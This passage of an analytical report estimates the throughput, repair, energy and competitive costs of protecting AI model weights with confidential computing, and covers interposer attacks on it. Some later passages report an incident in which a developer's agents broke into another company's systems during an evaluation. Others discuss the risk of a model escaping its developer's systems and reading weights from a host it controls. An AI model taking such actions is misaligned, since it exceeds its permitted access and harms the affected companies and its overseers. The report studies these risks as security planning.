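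Amazon, a large cloud provider, restricts operator access through its Nitro System. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that Amazon promises no operator access in its service terms, and that an outside company has checked the restrictions, which customers would find hard to verify themselves. Blocking logins is not enough on its own, because an administrator who can still duplicate or reconfigure a machine may be able to weaken its protection.

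A developer that runs its model on a customer's premises may need the customer's help to find faults. In a reference architecture that NVIDIA published for such deployments, the customer decides what operational data may be logged or kept, and the developer doesn't see the inputs or outputs. The developer therefore needs the customer's help to reproduce a fault that appears only with certain prompts. A developer that uses its own model for research on its own servers doesn't have this problem.

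### Tuning and fault-finding without a profiler

A profiler records when each GPU function starts and how long it takes, so engineers can see where a decode step loses time. Confidential mode disables this recording because it could reveal protected data. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Systems, still ran in confidential mode, but its tracing of CUDA calls and GPU activity turned off automatically. The restricted GPU timers, described earlier, also make automatic tuning unreliable.

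As partial substitutes, engineers can measure the throughput of the whole server, read a different clock on the GPU or trace the program's system calls on the CPU. Asad and Grunseid also used a GPU debug mode to time individual commands, but it slowed the system, so they didn't use those runs to measure throughput.

Debug mode is unsuitable for production copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could monitor a protected program running in it, so the key service should refuse to release the key to such a program. Engineers can still use debug mode on a test server with random numbers in place of the weights. A dense model would run mostly the same GPU functions with random weights, but a mixture-of-experts model might send tokens to different experts, so a fault caused by an overloaded expert might not appear.

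Profiling an unprotected server is easier but can miss the problem, because slow launches and blocking copies occur only when protection is on. This probably helps explain why researchers disagree about the causes of the slowdown. Verma and Drean refer their unanswered questions to Nvidia. A large developer might get answers from Nvidia's engineers, but it would still depend on them for problems it could otherwise investigate itself.

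Standard monitoring can also miss a slow GPU. The bad state that distorted one of Asad and Grunseid's early tests made a GPU report 100% utilization while it produced fewer tokens and used more power. Rebooting fixed it. If 5% of a fleet's GPUs were in this state and each lost 14% of its output, the fleet would lose 0.7% of its output, and a dashboard with only utilization would show those GPUs as the busiest. The approved metrics should therefore include tokens per second and power for each server.

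### How longer repairs reduce capacity

Availability is the share of time a server is able to work:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose a server runs for 1,000 hours between failures and an ordinary repair takes 2 hours. Hardening might add 6 hours to reproduce the fault on a test server, 1 hour for approval and 3 hours to build and review a fix, bringing the total repair time to 12 hours.

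| | Ordinary server | Hardened server |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Repair time | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Availability | 1,000 / 1,002 = 99.8% | 1,000 / 1,012 = 98.8% |
| Servers out of service in a fleet of 2,000 | about 4 | about 24 |

The hardened fleet would need about 1% more servers to provide the same capacity. The effect is larger if a copy of the model spans several servers and stops when any of them fails. With four servers per copy and independent failures, a copy would be available 99.2% of the time with 2-hour repairs and 95.3% with 12-hour repairs. Spare servers can keep the copy running, but the developer has to buy them.

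Real failures may be less frequent than in this example. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. If these GPUs were in 2,048 servers that ran the whole time, there was one interruption per 6,300 server-hours. At that rate, raising repair time from 2 to 12 hours would lower availability by 0.16 percentage points, from 99.97% to 99.81%. This estimate is rough because training strains servers differently from inference, and some faults might not have interrupted the job.

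Data on repair times would be more useful, because the restrictions change how long repairs take. None of the studies of confidential computing compares repair times with and without operator access, so the increase from 2 to 12 hours is an assumption that a developer would have to check against its own records.

### When automated repair makes up the difference

Restricting access need not make repairs slower. If nobody can log in and change a server by hand, servers running the same release are more alike, and a fault on one is easier to recognise on another. Software can restart a failed copy of the serving software, test the GPUs and move the work to a spare server without waiting for an engineer. But because the servers are alike, a faulty release can disable every one that installs it, so developers need to introduce releases in stages.

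Meta's training job needed significant manual intervention only three times during the 54 days, which suggests that automation can handle most interruptions. But Meta's software only had to restart the job, which is easier than repairing the failed hardware, and Meta's engineers developed that software without the restrictions of a hardened fleet.

Suppose automation fixes a share p of failures in half an hour and the rest take a hardened fleet 12 hours. The average repair time is

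0.5p + 12(1 − p)

The average repair in a hardened fleet takes less than 2 hours if automation fixes more than 87% of faults, so the fleet could have higher availability than an ordinary one whose engineers repair every fault by hand. But an ordinary fleet can use the same automation. If automation fixes 95% of faults in both fleets and manual repairs take 2 hours in the ordinary one, the average repair takes 1.08 hours in the hardened fleet and 0.58 in the ordinary one. With 1,000 hours between failures, the restrictions would then reduce availability by 0.05 percentage points, compared with one percentage point if people had to repair every fault in both fleets.

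## From server measurements to the cost of a whole fleet

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a whole inference fleet with protection on and off. The published tests cover one GPU or one server running one model. A fleet runs many kinds of work at once, and the loss from protection ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the work. An estimate for the fleet therefore has to weight each loss by the number of GPUs it affects.

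### Adding up the workloads

Let w be the share of the fleet's capacity that a workload takes up before protection, and L its throughput loss. To keep every workload's output at its old level, the developer has to multiply the number of GPUs by

sum over all workloads of w / (1 − L)

The table applies this to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 GPUs. The shares are invented, but the losses resemble results from earlier sections. On an eight-GPU server, tuned software lost about 3% with long answers and 14% with short ones. Untuned software lost 34 to 39% on a single GPU.

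| Workload | GPUs before | Throughput loss | GPUs after | Added GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned software, long answers | 600 | 3% | 618.6 | 18.6 |
| Tuned software, short answers | 300 | 14% | 348.8 | 48.8 |
| Untuned software | 100 | 35% | 153.8 | 53.8 |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | | 1,121.2 | 121.2 |

The fleet needs about 12% more GPUs. If every workload lost 3% of its throughput, it would need about 3% more. The untuned tenth of the fleet accounts for 44% of the extra GPUs, and moving it to software that loses only 3% would reduce the increase from 12% to 7%.

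Averaging the losses before converting them to GPUs gives too low a number, because the number of GPUs a workload needs rises faster than its loss. The weighted average loss here is 9.5%, which would suggest 10.5% more GPUs instead of 12.1%. But 9.5% is the right estimate of how much output the fleet loses if the developer adds no GPUs. Some developers may be unable to add any. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of inference capacity.

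The fleet total is most sensitive to errors in the largest workload. Single runs in Asad and Grunseid's tests are uncertain by about two percentage points. If that workload's 600 GPUs lost 1% or 5% instead of 3%, the fleet would need 10.9% or 13.4% more GPUs. A one-point error in the untuned tenth of the fleet would change the total by only about 0.2 points.

The formula also works for a fleet with several generations of hardware. Verma and Drean suggest planning for losses of about 14% on busy Hopper servers and 25 to 30% on busy Blackwell servers. These figures seem to apply to software that hasn't been changed for confidential mode, since their tests of unmodified vLLM at full load showed similar losses on Blackwell. If Blackwell lost 27.5%, a fleet with half its capacity on each generation would need about 27% more GPUs.

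Developers add whole copies of a model, which can increase the number of extra GPUs needed. A workload with ten copies and a 3% loss needs an eleventh copy, or 10% more GPUs. With 1,000 copies, this rounding hardly matters. Spare capacity can reduce the number of extra GPUs needed. A fleet that is only 80% busy at its peak could absorb the 12% without new GPUs, but it would then be about 90% busy, with half as much room for unexpected demand or failed servers.

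### When losses multiply and when they overlap

Hardening involves several measures, each with its own loss. Losses multiply when each one takes a share of the output that the others leave. Suppose confidential mode reduces each server's throughput by 3%, longer repairs keep 1% of the servers out of service, and slower releases leave the fleet with software that is 2.6% less productive. The remaining output is

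0.97 × 0.99 × 0.974 = 93.5%

and restoring it takes 6.9% more GPUs. A loss that affects the whole fleet can be applied after the sum over workloads. In the example of 1,000 GPUs, 1% lower availability would raise the requirement from 12.1 to 13.3% more GPUs.

If the GPU has to wait for one delay and then another within a single decode step, their times add. A step that takes 10 milliseconds grows to 12 if two measures each add 1 millisecond, and throughput falls by 16.7%. Compounding the two separate losses of 9.1% would give 17.4%. The error is small here, but it becomes much larger when both measures remove the same advantage.

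Multiplying separately measured losses can overstate the total when they share a cause. In Yin and Wang's tests of vLLM, turning off asynchronous scheduling reduced unprotected throughput by 8.2%, and turning on protection with asynchronous scheduling still enabled reduced throughput by 21.5%. If these losses multiplied, a protected server without asynchronous scheduling would produce about 3,260 tokens per second. They measured 4,104, because both changes removed the same overlap, which could be lost only once.

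Two measures can also cause a loss together that separate tests of each would miss. Suppose the GPU needs 10 milliseconds for a step, and the CPU prepares the next step in 6 milliseconds at the same time. A sandbox that adds 2 milliseconds of CPU work has no effect on throughput, because the CPU still finishes first. Encryption that adds 3 milliseconds has no effect on its own either. With both, the CPU needs 11 milliseconds and the GPU has to wait, so throughput falls by 9%.

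Asad and Grunseid describe the slowdowns from CPU commands and from encrypted NVLink traffic as "independent and additive". The number of commands and the amount of traffic can change separately, but their effects on throughput don't necessarily add, because one GPU may be waiting for its CPU process while another waits for data. Asad and Grunseid did not publish the test needed to check this, which would compare throughput on eight GPUs with both slowdowns, each one alone, and neither.

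The losses measured on one GPU and on eight should not be multiplied either, because a test on eight GPUs already includes the slow launches and blocking copies that occur on one. The most useful test would run a production workload on a fleet with all the hardening measures on, then repeat it with a different measure turned off each time.

### Why extra GPUs do not speed up one agent

An agent reads the result of one action before it chooses the next, so a second copy of the model cannot work on step 51 while the first is still on step 50. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code users, therefore recommends judging coding agents by how long a whole session takes, because the delay of a single request is only part of that time.

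If decoding takes up a share p of a run, and time per output token rises by a fraction x, the run takes longer by the factor

1 + p × x

If decoding takes up 70% of a run, the 51% rise that Asad and Grunseid measured on unpatched SGLang makes the run take 1 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 1.36 times as long. A ten-day research project would take 13.6 days. With a 3% rise, close to what they measured after adding the worker thread, it would take 10.2 days.

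The share of time spent decoding varies widely between agents. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that one workload, DABStep, spent 96 to 98% of its time running the model, though that includes reading prompts as well as decoding. An agent that launches training experiments and waits for their results might spend only a fifth of its time decoding.

| Share of the run spent decoding | Time per token up 3% | Time per token up 51% |
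|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% longer | 10% longer |
| 70% | 2.1% longer | 36% longer |
| 95% | 2.9% longer | 48% longer |

These figures don't include the longer wait for first tokens, which an agent faces at every model call. In the same SGLang test, that wait grew by 58%. If these waits took up another 10% of the run and grew by the same percentage, the run in the middle row would take 42% longer instead of 36%.

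A developer can gain some speed by adding GPUs and giving each server fewer requests, which shortens every decode step. Nemotron would need few extra GPUs because it could not use overlap scheduling even without protection, so it lost little. With 64 requests, a protected GPU took 22.17 milliseconds per token, compared with 21.81 without protection. Based on a straight line between the results for 32 and 64 requests, a protected GPU would match the unprotected speed with about 62 requests. Its throughput would then be about 2,550 tokens per second instead of 2,637, so matching both speed and total output would take 3.5% more GPUs. Matching total output alone would take 1.7% more.

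With the untuned software, cutting the load on each protected GPU from 64 requests to 16 does not restore the original speed. An unprotected GPU running Qwen3-8B with 64 requests produced a token for each request every 5.75 milliseconds on average, counting the wait for the first token. A protected GPU with 16 requests took 6.37 milliseconds. The developer would need 4.4 times as many GPUs to serve everyone at 16 requests per GPU, and each request would still take 11% longer.

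Slower runs also increase the number of agents working at any moment, all of which need memory for their context. The number of runs in progress equals the number started per hour multiplied by the hours each one lasts. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni's Reuters report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. To finish work at the same rate, a platform of that size would need about 30,600 agents running if each run took 2% longer, and about 40,700 if each took 36% longer.

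Nobody outside the company can tell how many GPUs 30,000 agents use, because many agents share a server and may spend much of their time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses a day of traces from three deployed applications, including a coding agent with 35,037 sessions. The sessions spent far more time idle, with their state kept for later, than working. Some of that idle time was spent waiting for users to think or approve an action, and a research agent working alone would mostly avoid those waits.

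### Where research agents fall in the range

Long outputs, high concurrency and tuned software all gave low losses on a server. The best public traces of coding agents suggest that their individual model calls are quite short, so research agents may not see such low losses, even though they run for hours and write a great deal in total.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The agents made an average of 8.8 model calls per user request. The median call had about 119,000 tokens of cached context, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output. The model has to stop writing whenever it needs the result of a tool call, so a long piece of work consists of many short outputs.

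The average output was about 523 tokens, higher than the median because some calls were much longer than the rest. The average is the better guide to throughput. At about that length, the roughly 25 milliseconds that protection added to each MiniMax-M2.7 request caused a 10% loss.

Long context should reduce that percentage, because reading a larger KV cache lengthens each decode step even without protection. If the longer steps doubled the server time per call, the same 25 milliseconds would cause a loss of about 5%.

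Long context also limits concurrency. For the hypothetical 60-layer model from earlier sections, 119,000 tokens of context take about 29 GB, and a server with 464 GB free for caches can hold only about 15 such agents at once. How this affects the loss depends on the software:

- On tuned software, fewer requests at once means more server time per request, so the fixed addition matters less. At the speed MiniMax reached with 16 requests, a 523-token answer takes about 307 milliseconds of server time, and an extra 25 milliseconds causes a loss of 7.5%.
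- On untuned software, fewer requests at once means a larger loss, such as the 48% for Kimi K2.6 with one request compared with 30% for 32.

For agents like those in TraceLab, a loss of 5 to 10% on tuned software is therefore a more realistic planning figure than 3%. This is a rough estimate from one model on one server, and none of the Blackwell studies tested the requests that such agents send, which combine a very long cached context with a short new prompt and a short answer. A research agent that reasons for thousands of tokens between tool calls would lose closer to 3%.

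Long prompts add to the loss mainly when the cache misses. In Zhu and colleagues' TraceLab data, the cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens, so the model rarely had to process a whole conversation again. When it did, the cause was usually a long pause before the user's next message. A research agent without a user avoids those pauses, but a long experiment can create a similar gap. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls in the traces and 85% of tool time.

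If a server discards an agent's context during such a gap, it has to process all 119,000 tokens again. For MiniMax with its attention layers split between GPUs, protection added about 2.6 milliseconds per 1,000 prompt tokens. If that rate held for prompts this long, which nobody has tested, protection would add about 0.3 seconds of server time to each reprocessing. The extra time is trivial after an hour-long experiment, but matters more if an agent loses its context every few minutes.

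Tool calls therefore raise the throughput loss on tuned software, because they break the work into short answers. But more tool time means a smaller delay to the whole run, because running a test or waiting for an experiment takes no longer when the model slows down.

Among other internal work, generating large amounts of training data should have a loss near the low end, because it can use long answers and full batches, and nobody is waiting for any one answer. Interpretability research may be at the high end. Verma and Drean mention interpretability software that could not use CUDA graphs. Without graphs, vLLM lost 48% of its throughput in Asad and Grunseid's test of a 9-billion-parameter model. If 5% of a fleet's capacity went to work with that loss, the fleet would have to grow by 4.7% for this work alone.

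Developers who want individual agents to finish quickly may also use speculative decoding, which had some of the largest losses under protection. The workloads where speed matters most to a research group could therefore need the most software tuning before it turns protection on.

### Energy per token

Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that protection does not increase energy use fits their results for Nemotron, but not the 29% increase per token for unpatched Qwen3-8B. Dividing the GPU's power by its throughput gives the energy:

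| Test | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched, 64 requests | 687 W / 11,137 tokens/s = 0.062 J per token | 543 W / 6,805 tokens/s = 0.080 J per token | +29% |
| Nemotron, overlap off, 16 requests | 577 W / 1,195 tokens/s = 0.483 J per token | 545 W / 1,161 tokens/s = 0.469 J per token | −3% |
| Nemotron, overlap off, 32 requests | 686 W / 1,930 tokens/s = 0.355 J per token | 672 W / 1,884 tokens/s = 0.357 J per token | +0.4% |
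| Nemotron, overlap off, 64 requests | 728 W / 2,637 tokens/s = 0.276 J per token | 712 W / 2,592 tokens/s = 0.275 J per token | −0.5% |

The changes for Nemotron are too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen3-8B uses extra energy because a GPU still draws power while it waits, so fixing the software would save that energy and recover the lost throughput.

The increase matters for a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity. To restore Qwen3-8B's output, a developer needs 64% more GPUs. Each GPU draws 21% less power, so total GPU power rises by 29%. If the CPUs, fans and network cards in each eight-GPU server drew a hypothetical 3 kW with or without protection, total server power would rise by 41%. A site that had to stay within its old GPU power could run 27% more GPUs at the lower wattage, but would still produce 23% fewer tokens than before.

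The increase is smaller for the mixed fleet of 1,000 GPUs. Its GPUs would use about 10% more energy for the same output if those running tuned software drew the same power as before and the untuned tenth matched the Qwen3-8B results. This assumes that every GPU drew equal power at the start. Asad and Grunseid published no power readings for MiniMax, so it is a guess that power draw stays the same for tuned software on several GPUs.

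The readings also cover only the GPU, although the CPU does much of the encryption. The CPU's encryption work probably adds little during decode, since it took 0.5% of CPU time in the vLLM test with CUDA graphs. It could add more on servers that constantly move agents' context between main memory and the GPU.

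## Whether developers under competitive pressure would pay

AI developers compete to reach the next level of capability first. A developer deciding whether to protect its research copies therefore needs to know how many days it would fall behind rivals that don't protect theirs.

### From lost output to lost days

Suppose better methods multiply what a developer gets from the same hardware by g every year. If protection takes away a share L of its output, the developer is back at its old level after t years, when gᵗ = 1/(1 − L). The delay is therefore

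t = ln(1/(1 − L)) / ln(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates g for training. It uses scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, then compares capability with training compute. The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year among the most capable models. It fell about ninefold a year among models with the most efficient methods, with estimates ranging from threefold to 40-fold.

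| Throughput loss | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 6 | Delay if g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 days | 6 days | 5 days |
| 5% | 17 days | 10 days | 9 days |
| 10% | 35 days | 21 days | 18 days |
| 35% | 143 days | 88 days | 72 days |

The first three rows cover the losses that are plausible for research agents on tuned software, and the last is typical of untuned software.

The values of g are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. The yearly gain for the most capable models could be anything from none to fiftyfold, depending on the family. At fiftyfold, better methods would make up a 5% loss in 5 days. With no gain, they would never make it up, and the developer would have to buy more GPUs.

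The table probably overstates the delay for a developer whose compute is also growing. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, and better methods account for only about 0.3 units of that. At the full rate of 0.55, a 5% loss delays the developer by about 6 days and a 35% loss by about 48.

Hardening inference also doesn't slow training or experiments. If research agents used a fifth of a developer's research compute, a 5% loss for the agents would be 1% of the total, or a delay of 2 to 3 days. But this estimate treats agents' tokens as equivalent to training compute, and nobody seems to have measured how much a new model is delayed when research agents produce fewer tokens.

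### Whether the delay keeps growing

The formula gives a fixed delay. A developer with a slower research fleet might instead fall further behind every year, because the research it missed would have produced some of the better methods. If research slowed by 5% and compute never grew, the developer would be 18 days behind after one year and 37 after two.

Growing compute limits this effect. Suppose every developer's research compute doubles each year. A developer that loses 5% of it to security measures always has as much compute as an unprotected rival had 27 days earlier, since 2^(27/365) is about 1/0.95. If progress depends only on current compute and on the methods and models a developer already has, the protected developer can never be more than 27 days behind. This holds even if better models speed up research. For a 35% loss, the limit is 227 days. A fixed delay is therefore a fair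 assumption while compute grows quickly, but not if a shortage of chips or electricity stops the growth.

A delay to individual agents does accumulate, because extra GPUs can't make one agent write faster. In the earlier example, an agent's run took about 2% longer on tuned software and 36% longer on untuned software. If a chain of such runs sets the pace of research, the developer falls behind by about a week every year on tuned software and about three months on untuned software.

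Ho and colleagues found that frontier AI capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If AI-run research speeds up progress again, a ten-day delay will put a developer further behind in capability than it does now.

### How much ten days matter

The ten most capable models in the comparison by Ho and colleagues were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Open models, which anyone can download, are also about four months behind closed ones, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A 10-day delay would use up little of a four-month lead, but an 88-day delay would use up most of it.

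Release dates affect revenue too. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic, in its October 2026 share prospectus, attributed more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue to models less than six months old. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones.

A developer could make up for the lost output by buying more GPUs, if it can get them. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers. If internal research copies used a tenth of that capacity, making up for a 5% loss would cost about $2.2 billion over the life of the contracts, or about 0.5% of the commitment. For software that is already tuned, then, money alone is unlikely to decide whether a developer hardens its fleet.

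### What theft would cost the developer

A developer might accept the delay because theft could do it far more harm. Anthropic's prospectus names nation-states, state-sponsored groups and its own staff as possible thieves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It mentions people who might be hired under a false identity and employees who might be pressured to hand over data.

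Suppose a developer is 120 days ahead of a rival and would lose that lead if the rival obtained its weights. Protection that sets the developer back 10 days is worthwhile on competitive grounds alone if it lowers the probability of such a theft by more than 10/120, or about 8 percentage points. Protection that sets it back 88 days would have to lower the probability by more than about 73 points. Few developers would believe that one measure could reduce the risk that much, especially if thieves could steal a less secure copy instead.

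Two things weaken this motive. First, a stolen model loses much of its commercial value within months if open models catch up that quickly. Second, the victims of attacks made with a stolen copy would bear most of the damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protection.

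### Customers have asked for protection, but research copies have none

Companies already accept the slowdown from confidential computing when customers want privacy or when the model runs on someone else's premises. NVIDIA announced that its confidential computing would help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, its Model Vault Encrypted service runs on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Dell and SpaceXAI protecting SpaceXAI's weights and customers' data on the customers' own premises.

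Neither reason applies to copies that do research for their own developer, but customer demand could still help indirectly. Once a developer has tuned its serving software for protected customers, its research copies can use the same software, and the main remaining drawback is the slowdown.

This only helps on chips that have a confidential mode. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang notes that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, so copies of the same model on those chips could remain the easiest target.

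### Less reason to distrust one's own machines

In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the model's owner and the infrastructure's administrator are separate parties, and the owner can't trust the administrator not to extract the model. When a developer owns the servers and employs the administrators, that conflict seems to disappear, along with much of the reason to encrypt data between a CPU and a GPU in the same machine.

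This is the most serious objection to giving up speed and capacity for hardening, but it assumes, often wrongly, that the developer's own staff control the host and that only trusted people have administrator powers. Developers rent much of their hardware, as Anthropic's commitments show, so another company's staff may control the host. And an intruder who steals an administrator's password gains that administrator's powers.

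AI agents are a third kind of insider. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the risk of the company's own models breaking out of its systems, as well as the usual risk of weight theft. An agent that gained control of a host could read the weights of any unprotected model there. Confidential VMs would prevent this unless the agent could get into the VM itself. Confidential Bare Metal, described earlier, would give less protection because the developer's own administrators remain trusted.

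A developer can also reduce these risks with measures that use almost no GPU time, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and blocking outgoing network traffic. A rational developer would take these measures first, and would adopt confidential computing only if it thought the remaining risk justified the slowdown.

### The work that the percentages leave out

NVIDIA advertises that customers can move any model into a protected environment "without code changes". The model will run, but the small performance losses NVIDIA reported were for serving software that engineers had modified for confidential mode. A developer that doesn't modify its serving software should expect losses closer to those in the last row of the table.

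Slower releases and repairs cause further delay. In earlier examples, a two-week security review of each software release reduced output by 2.6%, and longer repairs reduced it by about 1%. At sixfold yearly gains, these losses equal delays of about 5 days and 2 days, which together are longer than the 6-day delay from a 3% throughput loss. A developer that studies only the encryption benchmarks could therefore miss about half of the delay.

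*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a design that would reduce the delay to releases. Most of the serving software stays outside the trusted area, where engineers can change it often without affecting security. A small program in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. It accepts only code signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

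That arrangement suits agents that only need to call a finished model. It suits researchers less well if they write new GPU code every day, because somebody has to review each version. Interpretability researchers also need to inspect the model's internals. A developer could protect the many standard copies that agents use and confine such research to a few closely guarded servers. The developer would keep most of its flexibility, but those servers would need other protection as strong as the encryption elsewhere.

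### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Developers also have to consider how much protection they get in return for the slowdown. Since 2025, researchers have shown that confidential computing can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. Their attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between the CPU and its memory and observes the encrypted data passing through.

According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only against the older DDR4 memory, while *TEE.fail* works against DDR5 and so affects current servers with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail* in October 2025. SC Media reports that the equipment was cheap and used off-the-shelf electronics. The attack succeeds partly because the encryption is deterministic, so identical data can produce identical ciphertext,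 which reveals patterns.

The researchers could extract secret keys, including keys used for attestation. Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on the confidential VM, and they showed that they could break that attestation too. This threatens the whole design, because an attacker who can forge an attestation report could get the key server to send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

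The vendors do not intend to fix this. Intel (2025) repeated in its notice *TEE.fail* that physical attacks of this type are outside what its protection is meant to stop. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to have high overhead. The published slowdowns for confidential inference do not include these countermeasures, so a developer that adopted them would probably see a larger slowdown.

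There is no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Guards, locked racks and a key server that accepts only registered machines would also make it much harder to use. Confidential computing is still useful against remote intruders and dishonest administrators who can't touch the hardware, but it doesn't satisfy RAND's SL4 condition that the protected environment resist physical attack. The most capable states may be able to recruit someone inside a data centre, so a developer defending against them has to pay for physical security as well.

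### No public commitment to protect internal copies

No leading AI developer appears to have said publicly that it runs the model copies it uses for internal research under confidential computing. Anthropic came closest in June 2025, when it wrote that it was developing a system for its own use. It described the work as early, and planned to rely on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor until the hardware improved. A system that trusts the hypervisor would also avoid much of the encrypted path where researchers have measured slowdowns.

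OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* lists trusted computing for AI accelerators first among six security measures, but describes it as a goal that needs research and investment. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* named "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among new controls for the Astra model. These protections could include confidential computing, or only stronger encryption of stored weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* contains a guess that OpenAI and Anthropic are building such systems, but gives no evidence that they use them internally.

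A developer's silence is weak evidence that its research fleet is unprotected, because companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Still, a developer that protected its research fleet could say so without helping thieves much, and might gain trust by doing so.

### What developers gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays for security in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. It gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic described its measures on 31 August. The table separates fears of weight theft from fears about what AI agents might do.

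| Measure | Main concern | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Attackers, including weight thieves, and growing use of agents | From early April to early summer for most teams |
| OpenAI paused Astra work below its new security bar | Cyberattacks by agents or through misuse; weight protection was one of several controls | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August |
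| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Agent behaviour | Two weeks |
| OpenAI delayed its largest reinforcement learning run | Agent behaviour and security of the training environment | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside cyber evaluations | Agent behaviour | Several weeks for the training environments, with some still paused on 31 August |
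| OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning and actions | Agent behaviour | Continuing |

Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security work is the best evidence that a developer will make sacrifices to protect weights. The company explains that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Researchers also left training work to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. But the company set exit criteria from the start, and most teams had returned to their old work within months, so the effort doesn't show that it would accept slower inference indefinitely.

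OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, happened because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July evaluation. OpenAI wrote that its new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. In *Path to Astra*, however, OpenAI attributes the delay to protections against cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model, not to protections against weight theft.

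By the earlier formula, a two-week halt to all research delays it as much as a permanent throughput loss of 4 to 8%. But this comparison overstates how willing developers would be to accept the loss from tuned protection. The pauses stopped only part of the companies' research, and the idle GPUs could do other work. The incidents were public, which put pressure on the companies to respond, whereas a theft that never happens attracts no attention. Both companies also slowed some work at about the same time, so neither necessarily fell behind the other. Above all, a developer can end a pause when a rival pulls ahead, but ongoing protection keeps reducing throughput, so managers will reconsider it at every budget review.

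Monitoring is a closer parallel because it uses compute all the time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If that extra compute would otherwise run more research agents, the monitored fleet loses 17% of its potential output (1 − 1/1.2). That is more than the 5 to 10% loss estimated earlier for protected research agents on tuned software. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and when somewhat less capable models use tools in training and evaluations.

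OpenAI's figure shows that a leading developer will accept a large ongoing overhead on internal work when it takes the danger seriously, but not that OpenAI would accept a similar overhead to prevent theft. Monitoring can catch an agent's misconduct as it happens, and its value is obvious after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the figure soon after that incident, so it isn't yet clear whether the company will keep accepting the overhead as time passes.

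Anthropic's written policy, however, now makes its willingness to accept delay depend on its rivals. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The news site Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change concerned safety in general and was not a decision about encrypting inference.

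The company nevertheless paused some of its training that summer, so the policy is a poor guide to whether it would accept short interruptions, though it may be a better guide to whether it would accept a lasting disadvantage. Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

### What common rules would change

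If every developer had to protect its research copies, none would fall behind just by doing so. Anthropic argues for this kind of coordination on the pace of AI development, through a lawful and verifiable mechanism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does, and describes automating AI research as the core of its business plan. If he is right, being slower than its rivals would harm Anthropic most when the slower copies are the ones doing research.

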